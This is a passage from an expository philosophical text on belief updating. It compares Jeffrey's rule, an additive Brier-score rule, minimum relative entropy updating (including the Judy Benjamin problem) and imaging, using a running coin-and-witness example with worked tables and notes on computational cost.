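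Field had tied the factor to the sensory stimulus, and Daniel Garber objected that repeating a stimulus would then make the agent almost certain. If she heard a recording of the muffled word ten times, and each playing had a factor of 4, her odds on "same" would exceed a million to one. In Wagner's version, the factor represents what the agent learns rather than the stimulus, so a replay that teaches her nothing has a factor of 1. This answers Garber, but the agent now has to judge how much each experience adds to the earlier ones, and the rule includes no method for doing so.

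### Evidence that later evidence undermines

Suppose a radio may have been playing behind the door, loudly enough to drown out the witness. The agent's credence in this is 0.25, and she thinks it is independent of what the witness said. After she hears the muffled word, her credence in "same" rises to 0.8. Then she learns that the radio was on. The word she heard came from the radio, so her credence in "same" should fall back to 0.5.

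If she used Jeffrey's rule on the partition {"same", "different"}, it will stay at 0.8. Before she heard anything, her credence in the radio was 0.25 conditional on either report. Rigidity keeps both conditional credences at 0.25, so the radio and the report remain independent, and learning about one does not change her credence in the other.

Weisberg (2009) generalizes this argument in *Commutativity or Holism?*. Holism here is the view that the support an experience gives to any belief depends on background beliefs, so one could always learn something that would undermine that support. Philosophers call such information an undercutting defeater, meaning that it removes the support for a belief without being evidence that the belief is false. Weisberg proves that if a proposition was irrelevant to a cell of the partition before a rigid update, the update cannot make it a defeater for that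 cell.

Requiring order independence makes the problem worse. By Wagner's theorem, for the order of updates not to matter, the muffled word must have the same Bayes factor of 4 for an agent who already knows that the radio is on. She would then also raise her credence to 0.8 because of a word from the radio. The same dilemma arises for conditioning, which can never lower a credence of 1.

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied the rule to a partition for which rigidity fails. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also denies that there is a problem for Jeffrey's rule. On the coins, the agent can avoid the trouble by using four cells, one for each combination of what the witness said and whether the radio was on. Suppose the muffled word moves her credences as follows:

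| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Same", no radio | 0.375 | 0.675 |
| "Different", no radio | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| "Same", radio | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| "Different", radio | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Her credence in "same" is again 0.8, but now it will fall to 0.5 if she learns that the radio was on and rise to 0.9 if she learns that it was off.

Weisberg had anticipated this kind of reply. If the agent may always refine the partition, then in the limit each cell contains a single world, and almost any change of credence counts as an application of Jeffrey's rule. The result then depends entirely on the choice of inputs. Jeffrey thought the inputs were outside the scope of a theory of rationality because they result from unconscious processes or trained skill. Weisberg disagrees, arguing that someone who becomes more confident in Marxism after smelling strawberries has surely made a mistake.

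Konek treats the experience itself as the evidence, which leads to a rule with more detail about where the inputs come from. The agent estimates the chance of having that experience in each world. She then multiplies her old credence in each world by her estimate for that world and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The four numbers in the table come from this rule. With the radio off, the estimated chance of hearing such a word is 0.9 if the witness said "same" and 0.1 if she said "different". With the radio on, it is 0.5 either way.

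Konek's rule agrees with Jeffrey's if the estimates are equal for all worlds in the same cell and the ratio of the estimates for any two cells equals the factor by which the experience changed the odds between them. Otherwise, the agent may have to overrule her first reaction. In Konek's main example, a man's left arm tingles and his credence that he is about to have a heart attack jumps from 0.001 to 0.99. He estimates the chance of such an experience at 99% if he is having a heart attack. If he is not, he estimates it at 10% if he has been leaning on his elbow for an hour and 1% otherwise. If he thinks it equally likely that he has or hasn't been leaning on it, his new credence in a heart attack should be 0.018. It should fall to about 0.010 if he learns that he has been leaning on it.

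Konek's rule closely resembles conditioning in a larger space of possibilities that includes the experience itself. Gyenis (2014), in *Bayes rules all*, argues that Jeffrey's rule is also a special kind of conditioning in such an enlarged space. Konek's agent, however, needs no prior opinion about the experience. She only has to update as if she had held one. Konek also gives an accuracy argument: if an agent's credences over time do not fit the rule, there is another sequence of credences that does fit it and has higher expected accuracy under every possible chance function. This is a limited constraint, because the rule allows any estimates that are consistent with one another and with her beliefs about chances.

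The holism objection does not refute Jeffrey's formula, but it shows how much the formula leaves to the agent, who must choose a partition that separates all the circumstances that would change the significance of her experience. If there are ten possible sources of interference like the radio, each either present or absent, a two-cell partition grows to 2,048 cells.

### Updating by addition

Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, found that the accuracy arguments for conditioning do not extend to Jeffrey's rule if rigidity is not assumed from the start. Their agent accepts the new credences in the cells as a constraint. Among the probability functions that satisfy it, she picks the one with the lowest expected inaccuracy according to her old credences, using the Brier score summed over worlds.

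If her old credences in the worlds are a₁, …, aₙ and the candidate new credences are x₁, …, xₙ, the expected penalty equals the sum of (xⱼ − aⱼ)² plus a constant. So she moves to the permitted point nearest her old credences in Euclidean distance. Within each cell, this means adding the same amount to every world's credence instead of multiplying each by the same factor. If a negative amount would take a world's credence below zero, its new credence is zero and the remaining worlds in the cell absorb the difference.

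The table compares the two rules when the credence in "same" changes to 0.8, with the four combinations of coins and report as the worlds.

| | Prior | Jeffrey's rule | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match, "same" | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| No match, "same" | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Match, "different" | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| No match, "different" | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Total for a match | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

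The additive rule has the lower expected penalty under the prior, 0.700 against 0.738. But it also changes how reliable the agent thinks the witness is, even though she has learned nothing about that. She now thinks that a report of "same" is right only 75% of the time and that a report of "different" is never wrong.

The additive rule also does not turn into conditioning as the evidence becomes certain. Raising the credence in "same" to 1 yields a credence of 0.7 in a match, whereas conditioning yields 0.9. Leitgeb and Pettigrew think the two should differ, because learning something for certain removes worlds from consideration, while a constraint on credences leaves all the worlds under consideration, even those with credence zero. They count it as an advantage that the additive rule can raise a credence from zero, which neither conditioning nor Jeffrey's rule can do. For example, an agent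 who had given zero credence to the possibility that a witness was bribed could change her mind.

Levinstein, in *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*, considers the additive rule irrational. In his main example, someone is 95% sure that the car behind a door is blue rather than red, and has a credence of 0.0005 in ghosts, which she takes to be independent of the car's colour. The door opens, and in fairly good light she becomes 99% sure that the car is red. Her credence in ghosts then jumps to about 47%, because the rule adds the same large amount to both worlds with a red car, the one with ghosts and the one without. Jeffrey's rule leaves her credence in ghosts unchanged, as would conditioning if she were certain that the car was red.

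Adding rigidity to the constraints avoids this result, because Jeffrey's rule is then the only rule that satisfies them. Leitgeb and Pettigrew say that the two rules solve different problems, one with rigidity as a constraint and one without. Levinstein objects that if accuracy is what matters, it is ad hoc to require the agent to keep some conditional credences fixed at the expense of expected accuracy. He concludes that the Brier score is a bad measure of accuracy, and notes that a logarithmic score leads to Jeffrey's rule, which also makes the smallest change, measured by relative entropy, that satisfies the constraint.

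The ghost example is convincing against the additive rule but less so against the Brier score, because the rule also depends on the norm that the agent should rank her possible new credences by their expected accuracy by her old ones, which she already knows are out of date. Levinstein grants that this is odd but replies that the Brier score gives strange verdicts even without updating. Before the door opens, the woman in the example would, by that score, expect a person with the ghostly credences to be more accurate than a person with the credences that Jeffrey's rule recommends. A defender of the score could accept that verdict and deny that it bears on how she should update.

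### What the rule costs

Jeffrey's rule lets an agent use evidence that conditioning cannot take as input, but it does not reduce the computation. She needs P(A|Eᵢ) for every cell Eᵢ that keeps some credence to find her new credence in A. After a clear report of "same", she has to sum over the worlds where the report is "same". After a muffled report, she also has to sum over the worlds where it is "different". Since conditioning is a special case of Jeffrey's rule, the hardness results for exact and approximate conditioning apply to the rule too.

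Pearl's form of the input is easier to handle in a network. Each muffled report adds one variable with a single parent, which does not raise the treewidth of a network that already has any links. An agent with a thousand coins in a row could therefore still process 999 muffled reports exactly with the junction-tree algorithm. If her input is instead a final credence of 0.8 in some report, she must first compute her current credence in that report to find how much to change the odds, and that computation can be hard.

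Rejection sampling needs fewer runs when the evidence is uncertain. With a ratio of 4:1, the agent can keep every simulated run in which the witness says "same" and a random quarter of those in which the witness says "different". For twenty muffled reports on separate pairs, the agent needs about 12,000 runs for each one kept, compared with a million for twenty clear reports. The number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of reports.

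Updating to several final credences at once takes more computation. In the example with the report and the glimpse, neither order of updating left the agent with both 0.8 for "same" and 0.6 for a match. To satisfy both constraints, she can alternate between the two updates until her credences stop changing, a procedure called iterated proportional fitting, but each round requires another set of exact conditional credences.

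## Is the least change in relative entropy the right update?

When the agent alternates between setting her credence in "same" to 0.8 and her credence in a match to 0.6, the two updates gradually stop undoing each other. After four rounds she is at 0.795 and 0.6. The last column shows the limit:

| | Prior | Both constraints met |
|---|---|---|
| Match, "same" | 0.45 | 0.593 |
| No match, "same" | 0.05 | 0.207 |
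| Match, "different" | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| No match, "different" | 0.45 | 0.193 |

Many other distributions satisfy both constraints, including one in which the report and the match are independent. But the distribution in the table has the least relative entropy to the prior, 0.28 compared with 0.59 for the independent one.

Minimum relative entropy updating turns this into a general rule. The evidence consists of constraints on the new credences, and the agent moves to the distribution Q that minimizes D(Q‖P) subject to them. Each constraint requires a function fᵢ, which assigns a number to every world, to have an average of cᵢ under Q. For a credence of 0.8 in "same", f is 1 where the witness says "same" and 0 elsewhere, and c is 0.8. Constraints on odds and on conditional credences also fit this form, as van Fraassen (1981) points out in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in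 Probability Kinematics*.

### One factor for each constraint

The method of Lagrange multipliers gives the solution. It assigns a multiplier βᵢ to each constraint and a further multiplier λ to the requirement that the credences add up to 1. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each Q(w) is zero:

ln(Q(w)/P(w)) + 1 − λ − Σᵢ βᵢ fᵢ(w) = 0.

Solving for Q(w) gives

Q(w) = P(w) exp(Σᵢ βᵢ fᵢ(w)) / Z,

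where Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The agent then has to find the values of βᵢ that make the constraints true. (The rule of exponential weights, from online learning, has the same form.) Relative entropy is strictly convex in Q, so no second distribution can do equally well.

In the table, the agent multiplies every world where the witness says "same" by 9.6 and every world where the coins match by 0.32, then rescales. The factor for a match is below 1 even though the credence in a match has risen, because the change in "same" alone would have raised that credence to 0.74, above its new value.

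Williams showed in 1980 that conditioning is a special case, and he and Diaconis and Zabell (1982) showed the same for Jeffrey's rule. If the constraint is that E is certain, every Q that satisfies it has

D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖P(·|E)) − ln P(E).

The last term doesn't depend on Q, and the first is zero only when Q is P(·|E), so the agent should condition. If the constraints are new credences qᵢ in the cells of a partition, each fᵢ is 1 in its own cell and 0 elsewhere. All the worlds in a cell then get the same factor, which must be qᵢ/P(Eᵢ). This is Jeffrey's rule, with rigidity derived rather than assumed.

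### Why relative entropy?

Besides the agreement with conditioning and Jeffrey's rule, van Fraassen's reason for minimizing relative entropy is that it keeps the agent from jumping to conclusions. This reason is only as good as the measure of how much beliefs change. Leitgeb and Pettigrew's additive rule also makes the smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, but it gives different answers.

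John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried to settle the matter in 1980 with four axioms about how an updating procedure should behave:

1. Uniqueness: the prior and the constraints determine a single answer.
2. Invariance: renaming the worlds changes nothing except the names.
3. Subset independence: if separate constraints concern separate sets of worlds, the agent can update her conditional credences in each set by itself or all of them at once, with the same result.
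4. System independence: if separate constraints concern two independent systems, she can treat the systems separately or together, with the same result.

The first three requirements allow many ways of measuring change, and the fourth rules out all but relative entropy because only a logarithm turns the product of two independent probabilities into a sum. But this argument works only if "the same result" is read in a strong sense.

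Suppose the agent's credence in heads goes from 0.5 to 0.7 for coin X and to 0.6 for coin Y. Minimising relative entropy puts two heads at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the coins remain independent. Minimising Euclidean distance puts two heads at 0.40. Each coin still has the right credence, but the coins are now dependent, with heads on Y at 0.57 if X is heads and 0.67 if X is tails. Both methods satisfy the weak reading of the fourth axiom, which requires only that the credences for each system separately agree. The Euclidean method fails the strong reading, which also requires the joint distribution to be the product of the separate ones.

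*Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) points out that Shore and Johnson state the weak version in words but use the strong one in their derivation. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (Korbel, 2026) reports that Jos Uffink showed the weak version permits a family of measures. For a uniform prior, these measures rank distributions by raising each probability to some power q and summing the results. Relative entropy corresponds to the limit as q approaches 1, and the additive rule to q = 2. Korbel thinks the strong version goes too far, since constraints on each system alone do not show whether the systems are correlated.

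That worry is reasonable for a physicist who doesn't know whether two systems interact, but less reasonable for an agent who already has a prior. Here the prior makes the coins independent, and learning about each coin separately seems a poor reason to make them dependent. So the axioms are a fairly good argument for relative entropy over its rivals, if the constraints capture everything the agent has learned.

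### Judy Benjamin

Van Fraassen found a case where the rule's answer looks wrong. Judy Benjamin, a soldier from a film comedy, gets lost with her patrol during war games. Half of the area is Blue territory, which belongs to her own side, and half is Red. Each half contains a Headquarters area and a Second Company area, and Judy thinks all four quarters equally likely. She radios the duty officer, who doesn't know whether she is in Red territory but tells her that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Headquarters area there. Then the radio fails. How confident should she be that she is in Blue territory?

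The message requires odds of 3:1 within Red. We can write this as a constraint with f equal to 1 in Red Headquarters, −3 in Red Second Company and 0 in Blue, and a required average of zero. Before rescaling, the new credences are

¼e^(−3β) for Red Second Company, ¼e^β for Red Headquarters, and ½ for Blue.

The ratio of the second number to the first is e^(4β), which must equal 3, so e^β is the fourth root of 3, about 1.316. The three numbers are then 0.110, 0.329 and 0.5, which sum to 0.939. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.117, 0.351 and 0.533.

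Judy's credence in Blue has risen from 0.5 to 0.533, although the officer only told her about where she would be if she were in Red territory. With odds of 7:1 it would rise to 0.58, and as the odds grow without limit it approaches 2/3. The direction of the odds doesn't matter, so Blue would also have risen to 0.533 if the officer had said 1:3.

One can see where the increase comes from by splitting the relative entropy into two parts:

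D(Q‖P) = D(new split between Red and Blue ‖ old split) + Q(Red) × 0.131.

The 0.131 is the relative entropy from odds of 3:1 to even odds. The change inside Red is weighted by Judy's *new* credence in Red, so she can reduce her total change by lowering that credence. Leaving Blue at 0.5 gives a relative entropy of 0.0654, and the rule reduces this only very slightly, to 0.0633.

### Should Blue have gone up?

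The best defence of the answer comes from Williams, and van Fraassen added it in a footnote while his article was in press. As the odds go to infinity, Judy becomes certain that she isn't in Red Second Company. Conditioning on that proposition gives Blue a credence of 0.5/0.75 = 2/3, which is the limit of the rule's answers. If Blue's credence stayed at 0.5 at all finite odds, it would have to jump to 2/3 in the limit. Van Fraassen thought this argument might begin to justify the rule.

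Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, reject the premise that someone who learns "if A, then B" should condition on "not A, or B". Sarah and Marian plan to have drinks at a hotel tomorrow evening. Sarah thinks it may rain, but expects they could sit inside if it does. Marian finds out that a wedding party will be using the inside area if it rains, and tells Sarah that if it rains, they can't have their drinks there. Suppose Sarah's credence in rain is 0.5, and she is 90% sure of having drinks whether it rains or not. Conditioning on "no rain, or no drinks" would lower her credence in rain to 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09, even though the wedding party's booking is no evidence about the weather.

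For cases like Sarah's and Judy's, Douven and Romeijn propose that the credence in the "if" part should stay fixed. Judy would then have 1/2 for Blue, 3/8 for Red Headquarters and 1/8 for Red Second Company. These are new credences in the cells of a partition, so Jeffrey's rule solves a problem that many philosophers thought it could not. Minimising relative entropy in the other direction, D(P‖Q), gives the same answer. Judy's *old* credence in Red then weights the change inside Red, so changing her credence in Red would not reduce the relative entropy.

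Douven and Romeijn don't think that the credence in the "if" part should always stay fixed. In another of their examples, a jeweller has been shot in his store and robbed of a gold watch, perhaps by different people. Kate thinks that Henry may be the robber but strongly doubts that he could shoot anyone. When an inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him, she should become less confident that Henry was the robber. To cover mixed cases, Douven and Romeijn use a different distance, with weights for how reluctant the agent is to change each credence. The choice of weights can matter a lot. In their numerical example, the credence in the "if" part starts at 0.80, and the same 3:1 message leaves it at 0.71 with equal weights but at 0.13 with very unequal weights. They suggest that choosing the right rule for an occasion may be an art.

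Lukits (2014) argues in *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* that an intuitive approach to the case supports the higher number for Blue rather than 0.5, and that those who reject the higher number have misapplied assumptions about independence.

### How the message came to be sent

It is hard to decide between these answers because the story doesn't say how the officer came to send his message. Suppose he had told Judy, with certainty, that if she is in Red territory she is in the Headquarters area. If he had checked whether she was in Red Second Company and would have sent this message whenever she wasn't, her credence in Blue should rise to 2/3. But he might have known only that she was in one of the two Headquarters areas, Red or Blue, and mentioned just the Red one. He would then have sent the message half the time whether she was in Blue or Red,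 so it is no evidence either way and her credence in Blue should stay at 1/2.

Grünwald and Halpern generalize this diagnosis in *Updating Probabilities*. They distinguish a *naive* space, whose worlds describe only the matter of interest, from a *sophisticated* space, which also includes what the agent could have observed or heard and how probable that was in each world. They treat conditioning in the sophisticated space as correct and ask when a rule that uses only the naive space gives the same result.

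Ordinary conditioning can already go wrong in the naive space. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, are to be executed, each with probability 2/3. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names b. Conditioning on "b will die" raises a's chance of survival from 1/3 to 1/2. But the jailer had to name b if c is the survivor, and could have named either b or c if a is. If he names b with probability p when he has a choice, a's chance of survival is p/(1 + p), which is still 1/3 if he chooses at random and is 1/2 only if p = 1. But if p = 1, a would be certain to die if the jailer named c, and conditioning in the naive space would still give him a 1/2 chance of survival. No policy of the jailer's makes naive conditioning right for both answers.

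The general condition is called *coarsening at random*: the probability of receiving a given message is the same in every world where the message is true. Naive conditioning agrees with sophisticated conditioning exactly when this condition holds. It always holds if the possible messages form a partition, because each world then allows only one message. It usually fails when messages overlap.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that the corresponding condition for Jeffrey's rule is that the observation must have the same probability in every world within a given cell. With the muffled word, the chance of hearing such a word must depend only on what the witness said. The condition is demanding, but an agent can at least satisfy it in some realistic cases.

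They prove that minimum relative entropy updating agrees with sophisticated conditioning only in rare cases. Their theorem covers the simplest constraints that Jeffrey's rule cannot handle, new credences in two overlapping propositions, such as "the witness said 'same'" and "the coins match". Suppose that one of two messages will arrive, and that each sets both credences to their correct values given that message. Then the rule can agree with sophisticated conditioning on both messages only if both are "Jeffrey-like", which means that updating on one of the two credences already produces the other. A message that sets "same" to 0.8 is Jeffrey-like if it sets a match to 0.74, but not if it sets a match to 0.73 or 0.75. A pair of credences picked at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being Jeffrey-like.

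In an example with the coins, a second observer with an imperfect view of both the coins and the witness will send one of two equally likely messages. The first sets the probabilities of "same" and a match to 0.8 each, and the second sets them to 0.2 each. Under the rule, either message raises the agent's credence that the witness was right from 0.9 to 0.922. She therefore knows in advance that her credence will rise, which violates the martingale property, the requirement that her current credence equal the expected value of her later credence. This can never happen when she conditions in a sophisticated space.

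The proof starts by supposing that the rule agrees with conditioning. Then the average of the two new distributions, weighted by the probabilities of the messages, must be the prior. Each new distribution is the prior multiplied by one factor for the first proposition and another for the second, then rescaled. The average can give every world its prior probability only if the two factors are uncorrelated across the messages. But with only two messages, two quantities that both vary must be correlated. So one of the factors must be the same for both messages, and in fact equal to 1, which means that its constraint had no effect.

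### Learning and supposing

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised the underlying objection in 1971 against the physicist Edwin Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy, which is the same rule with a uniform prior. They showed that an agent can follow the principle and still obey the probability calculus only if she is certain beforehand that the constraint will have the value she already expects, in which case she learns nothing from it.

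The rule's answer of 0.533 is correct if the officer was 14% more likely to send the 3:1 message with Judy in Blue than with Judy in Red. That could be true, but the rule raises her credence in Blue for any odds except 1:1, so every message with other odds would also have to be more likely in Blue. If the officer was sure to state some odds, the probabilities of his possible messages add up to 1 in Blue and also in Red, so they cannot all be higher in Blue. The rule can agree with conditioning only if Judy was certain that he would say 1:1. According to Grünwald and Halpern, Teddy Seidenfeld strengthened the result in 1986 and showed that, under very weak conditions, no sophisticated space makes conditioning agree with the rule on messages like Judy's.

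*Regression to the mean and Judy Benjamin* accepts part of this criticism. It argues that van Fraassen's calculation, which raises the credence in Blue, is better than leaving that credence at 0.5, but that it violates reflection, also called the martingale property.

Brian Skyrms replied in 1987 that critics and defenders had confused two uses of the rule. He agreed that it fails as a general rule for learning, but thought it reasonable for *supposing*, which means asking what the probabilities would be if a constraint held. An engineer might ask how a machine's parts would behave if its average load were 10% higher. She doesn't expect to be told that it is, and she may be sure that it isn't. Her present credences therefore don't have to be an average of those she would have under various suppositions, and Friedman and Shimony's argument does not apply. But this defence abandons the rule's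 original purpose, which was to determine what an agent should believe after getting evidence that conditioning cannot handle.

The rule works well for one kind of learning, where the constraint is an average observed in a large sample. Grünwald and Halpern note that the rule and sophisticated conditioning almost coincide in that case. Suppose the agent hears about ten separate pairs of coins, each with its own report, and learns that eight of the reports were "same" and six of the pairs matched. Exact conditioning on these totals gives a credence of 0.595 that the first pair matched and had a report of "same". The rule, with constraints of 0.8 and 0.6, gives 0.593.

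The reason is that if a large sample has the observed averages, its frequencies are almost certainly close to the minimum relative entropy distribution. The probability that they are not close falls exponentially as the sample grows. Judy's 0.533 would be right if the officer had reported on a large number of soldiers scattered at random, and had said that three-quarters of those who ended up in Red were in Headquarters. Such a lopsided result is more likely if fewer soldiers landed in Red.

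Judy, however, got a message about herself. She could not have listed in advance everything the officer might have said, and Grünwald and Halpern stress that such a list may be impossible to draw up until after the fact. But she only needs to judge how likely the message she heard was in each of three regions, as Konek's agent does with an experience. If she sees no reason for the officer to say this more often to soldiers in Blue, her credence in Blue stays at 0.5.

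### What the rule costs

The hardness results for conditioning apply here, as they do to Jeffrey's rule. The agent also has to find the multipliers. It usually starts with a guess, computes the average of each fᵢ under the resulting distribution, raises βᵢ if the average is too low or lowers it if the average is too high, and repeats. Each repetition requires sums over all the worlds, the same kind of sum that makes conditioning hard.

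Singh and Vishnoi (2013), in *Entropy, Optimization and Counting*, worked out how this compares with counting. Suppose the agent knows that a thousand coins satisfy some formula, treats all the formula's solutions as equally likely, and then receives a new credence in heads for each coin. The least-change update gives each coin a factor and makes the probability of a world proportional to the product of the factors for the coins that land heads. A thousand numbers then describe a distribution over as many as 2^1000 worlds. This helps only if the numbers themselves are not astronomically long. Singh and Vishnoi proved that they need not be, provided the new credences are not too close to the limits of what the possible worlds allow.

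They then showed that an agent who can compute approximate weighted counts of the possible worlds can find a distribution that nearly satisfies the constraints and has nearly the maximum entropy. She needs only polynomially many counts. The same holds for minimising relative entropy to a prior that treats the coins as independent but not fair. So the satisfiability solvers that make approximate counting practical for many formulas also help compute these distributions.

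Conversely, anyone who can approximate these distributions can approximately count the possibilities, given a fast way to check which combinations of credences are achievable. One of Singh and Vishnoi's examples is the perfect matching, which divides all the points of a network into linked pairs. If the points fall into two groups with links only between the groups, a fast approximate counting method exists, and they used it to obtain the first efficient algorithm for maximum entropy distributions over these matchings. For networks in general, nobody in 2013 had a fast method for either problem, but their result shows that solving one would solve the other.

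Variational updating reduces computation by minimising relative entropy over a tractable family of distributions. Sometimes the constraints require little computation even without this restriction. Suppose a thousand coins lie in a row, with a witness for each pair of neighbours, and the agent learns how many of the 999 pairs match. To condition on the exact number, the junction-tree algorithm must carry a running total from one end of the row to the other, which can make its tables up to a thousand times larger. If she instead constrains the *expected* number of matches, every matching pair gets the same factor, the tables stay the same size, and she has to find only one multiplier.

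## When is it right to move probability to the nearest world instead of conditioning?

Skyrms defended minimum relative entropy as a rule for supposing. Imaging, which David Lewis introduced in 1976, was designed for a kind of supposing. Lewis wanted to know how probable the sentence "if A, then B" is. He had already shown that taking this probability to be P(B|A), the obvious candidate, leads to absurd results. Robert Stalnaker had proposed that the sentence is true in a world if B is true in the most similar, or "nearest", world where A is true. The sentence's probability is then the total probability of all the worlds whose nearest A-world is also a B-world. The agent can calculate this total by moving each world's probability to its nearest A-world and then adding up the probability on worlds where B is true.

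Moving probability this way is called imaging on A. A world where A is already true is its own nearest A-world, so it keeps its probability. *Imaging Uncertainty* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) repeats Lewis's example of three worlds with probability 1/3 each. A is true in the first two, and the second is the nearest A-world to the third. Conditioning on A gives the first two worlds 1/2 each. Imaging gives the first 1/3 and the second 2/3, because all of the third world's probability moves to the second.

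Lewis thought that conditioning and imaging both change the agent's credences as little as possible, but in different senses. Conditioning on A preserves the ratios between the probabilities of A-worlds, so two that were equally probable remain so. Imaging can change those ratios, but it moves each world's probability only to the most similar A-world. The agent therefore has to know how similar worlds are to one another, which isn't necessary for conditioning or minimizing relative entropy.

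### Replacing the card

Suppose the witness writes the report on a card. The nearest world where the card reads "same" is presumably one where the coins lie as they do and only the writing differs. Imaging then moves the probability of each "different" world to the "same" world with the same coins:

| | Prior | Conditioning on "same" | Imaging on "same" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match, "same" | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
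| No match, "same" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Match, "different" | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| No match, "different" | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The credence in a match stays at 0.5. If the agent has simply read the witness's card, this is a mistake, because she has ignored a witness who is right 90% of the time, and her credence should be 0.9. But if a prankster who never saw the coins has replaced the witness's card with one that reads "same", 0.5 is correct.

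Eva and Hartmann, in *The Logic of Partial Supposition*, make the same point with a barometer. Someone who supposes that the barometer *is* low should expect a storm, but someone who supposes that a miracle had set the needle to low should not, since the needle would no longer depend on the weather. If she supposes instead that a miracle had lowered the atmospheric pressure, she should expect a storm, because pressure affects the weather. Philosophers call the first supposition indicative and usually model it with conditioning. They call the two miracle suppositions subjunctive and usually model them with imaging. Causal decision theorists, including Lewis and James Joyce, use imaging to evaluate actions because they want to know what an action would bring about, which may differ from what it would be evidence for.

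Joyce holds that imaging is not a rule for learning, because it doesn't preserve the evidence the agent already has. Imaging shows what she would believe if some proposition were true, even one she knows to be false. Conditioning can't be used on a proposition she knows to be false, because it would require dividing by zero. Lewis and Stalnaker were more willing to treat imaging as a way to learn.

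In 1992, the computer scientists Katsuno and Mendelzon distinguished two ways of changing a database. *Revision* takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same, while *update* brings the database into line with a world that has changed. Leitgeb applies this distinction to probabilities in *Imaging all the People*. Conditioning suits news about a fixed world, and imaging may suit news that the world has changed, if the way it changed doesn't depend on what the agent believed. Reading the card gives the first kind of news, and finding out about the prankster gives the second.

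If the agent images when she should condition, she violates two of the properties from the first section. Conditional on "same", her credence in a match was 0.9 and is now 0.5, so the change isn't rigid. The martingale property also fails, because imaging on either report lowers her credence that the witness was right from 0.9 to 0.5. She can foresee this drop, and a bookmaker can use it to win money from her whatever the witness writes.

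Conditioning can also give the right answer about the prankster if the agent has thought of him beforehand. The proposition "a prankster put down a card that reads 'same'" is stronger than "the card reads 'same'", and conditioning on it leaves the probability of a match at 0.5. In *A Characterization of Imaging in Terms of Popper Functions*, Cross (2000) proved a similar general result, that imaging on A can always be described as conditioning on some proposition that entails A, if probabilities conditional on zero-probability propositions are allowed.

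The larger space also covers cases that neither rule handles in the smaller one. Suppose the agent was 20% confident beforehand that the prankster would come, and now sees a card that reads "same" without knowing who left it. Conditioning gives her a credence in a match of 0.46/0.60, or about 0.77. Imaging doesn't require a prior probability that a prankster would come, but she can use it only if she already knows that one did.

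### Dividing a world's probability

Often several worlds are equally near. *General imaging* allows for this with a transfer function T(v, w), the fraction of world v's probability that goes to world w when the agent images on A. The fractions leaving each world add up to 1, and a world where A is true keeps everything. The new probability of w is

new(w) = Σᵥ P(v) T(v, w).

The transfer function can also represent the effects of a change. Suppose the agent images on "the coins match", picturing someone who turns over coin Y whenever the coins differ. If the person turns the coin before the witness looks, the witness will report on the altered coins. For each world where the coins differ, the agent should then move 90% of the probability to a world where the card reads "same" and 10% to one where it reads "different", so the credence in "same" rises to 0.9. If the person turns the coin after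 the witness has written the card, the card does not change in any world, and the credence in "same" remains 0.5.

Peter Gärdenfors proved in 1982 that general imaging is the only kind of rule that preserves mixtures. A mixture is a weighted average of probability functions, and a rule preserves mixtures if averaging and then updating always gives the same result as updating and then averaging with the same weights.

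Conditioning doesn't have this property. If Ann is certain the coins match, Bob is certain they don't, and both think the witness is right 90% of the time, then the even average of their credences is the prior in the table. When both condition on "same", Ann stays at 1 and Bob at 0, so the average is 0.5. But conditioning the average itself gives 0.9, because "same" was nine times as probable for Ann as for Bob, and conditioning increases Ann's weight accordingly. Imaging gives 0.5 whether the averaging comes before or after the update. Leitgeb suggests imaging for groups that form a joint opinion by averaging, since the result is the same whether the members update separately or the group updates as a whole. In this example, though, the group's credence was already 0.5, so with imaging it learns nothing from an honest witness about whether the coins match.

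One half of Gärdenfors's theorem holds because the formula is linear in P. The other half uses the fact that any P is a mixture of functions that are each certain of a single world, weighted by the worlds' probabilities. Applying a rule that preserves mixtures to P therefore gives the same result as applying it to each of these functions and averaging the results with the same weights. The transfer function for a world v is defined as the result of applying the rule to the function that is certain of v.

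### How much computation imaging saves

By the theorem, a limited agent can deal with each world separately, in any order, without calculating P(A). In the earlier example, twenty witnesses all reported "same" about twenty pairs of coins, and rejection sampling threw away about a million runs for each one it kept. If pranksters replace all twenty cards, the agent images on those reports by simulating the coins and writing "same" on every card herself, and she keeps every run.

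The same shortcut works in any Bayesian network where the arrows represent causes. The agent fixes the variable's value, ignores the arrows into it, and lets the simulation continue. No run is discarded, so sampling works as well as it does without evidence. Judea Pearl has discussed imaging as a way to represent actions.

Imaging shouldn't be used to approximate conditioning, though, because the two calculate different quantities. The imaging estimate for the coins converges quickly, but to 0.5 rather than to the conditional probability. Imaging can also be hard to compute, because the agent has to find the nearest world where a formula is true, and for a complicated logical formula, finding any such world can be as hard as the satisfiability problem.

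She also has to supply the transfer function, which can determine the whole answer. Suppose she decides that similarity depends more on whether the witness was right than on how the coins lie. If the coins differ in a world and the witness correctly reports this, the nearest "same" world is then one where the coins match and the witness is still right. Imaging on "same" now yields 0.9. Schwarz, in *Imaging, counterfactuals, and expected conditional chance*, calls the imaging analysis of such suppositions "fairly empty, and therefore fairly safe". The coin example supports this, since she can get either number by choosing a suitable notion of similarity. In the prankster's case, 0.9 is wrong because replacing a card doesn't turn over a coin, and the agent must know this causal fact before she can use the rule.

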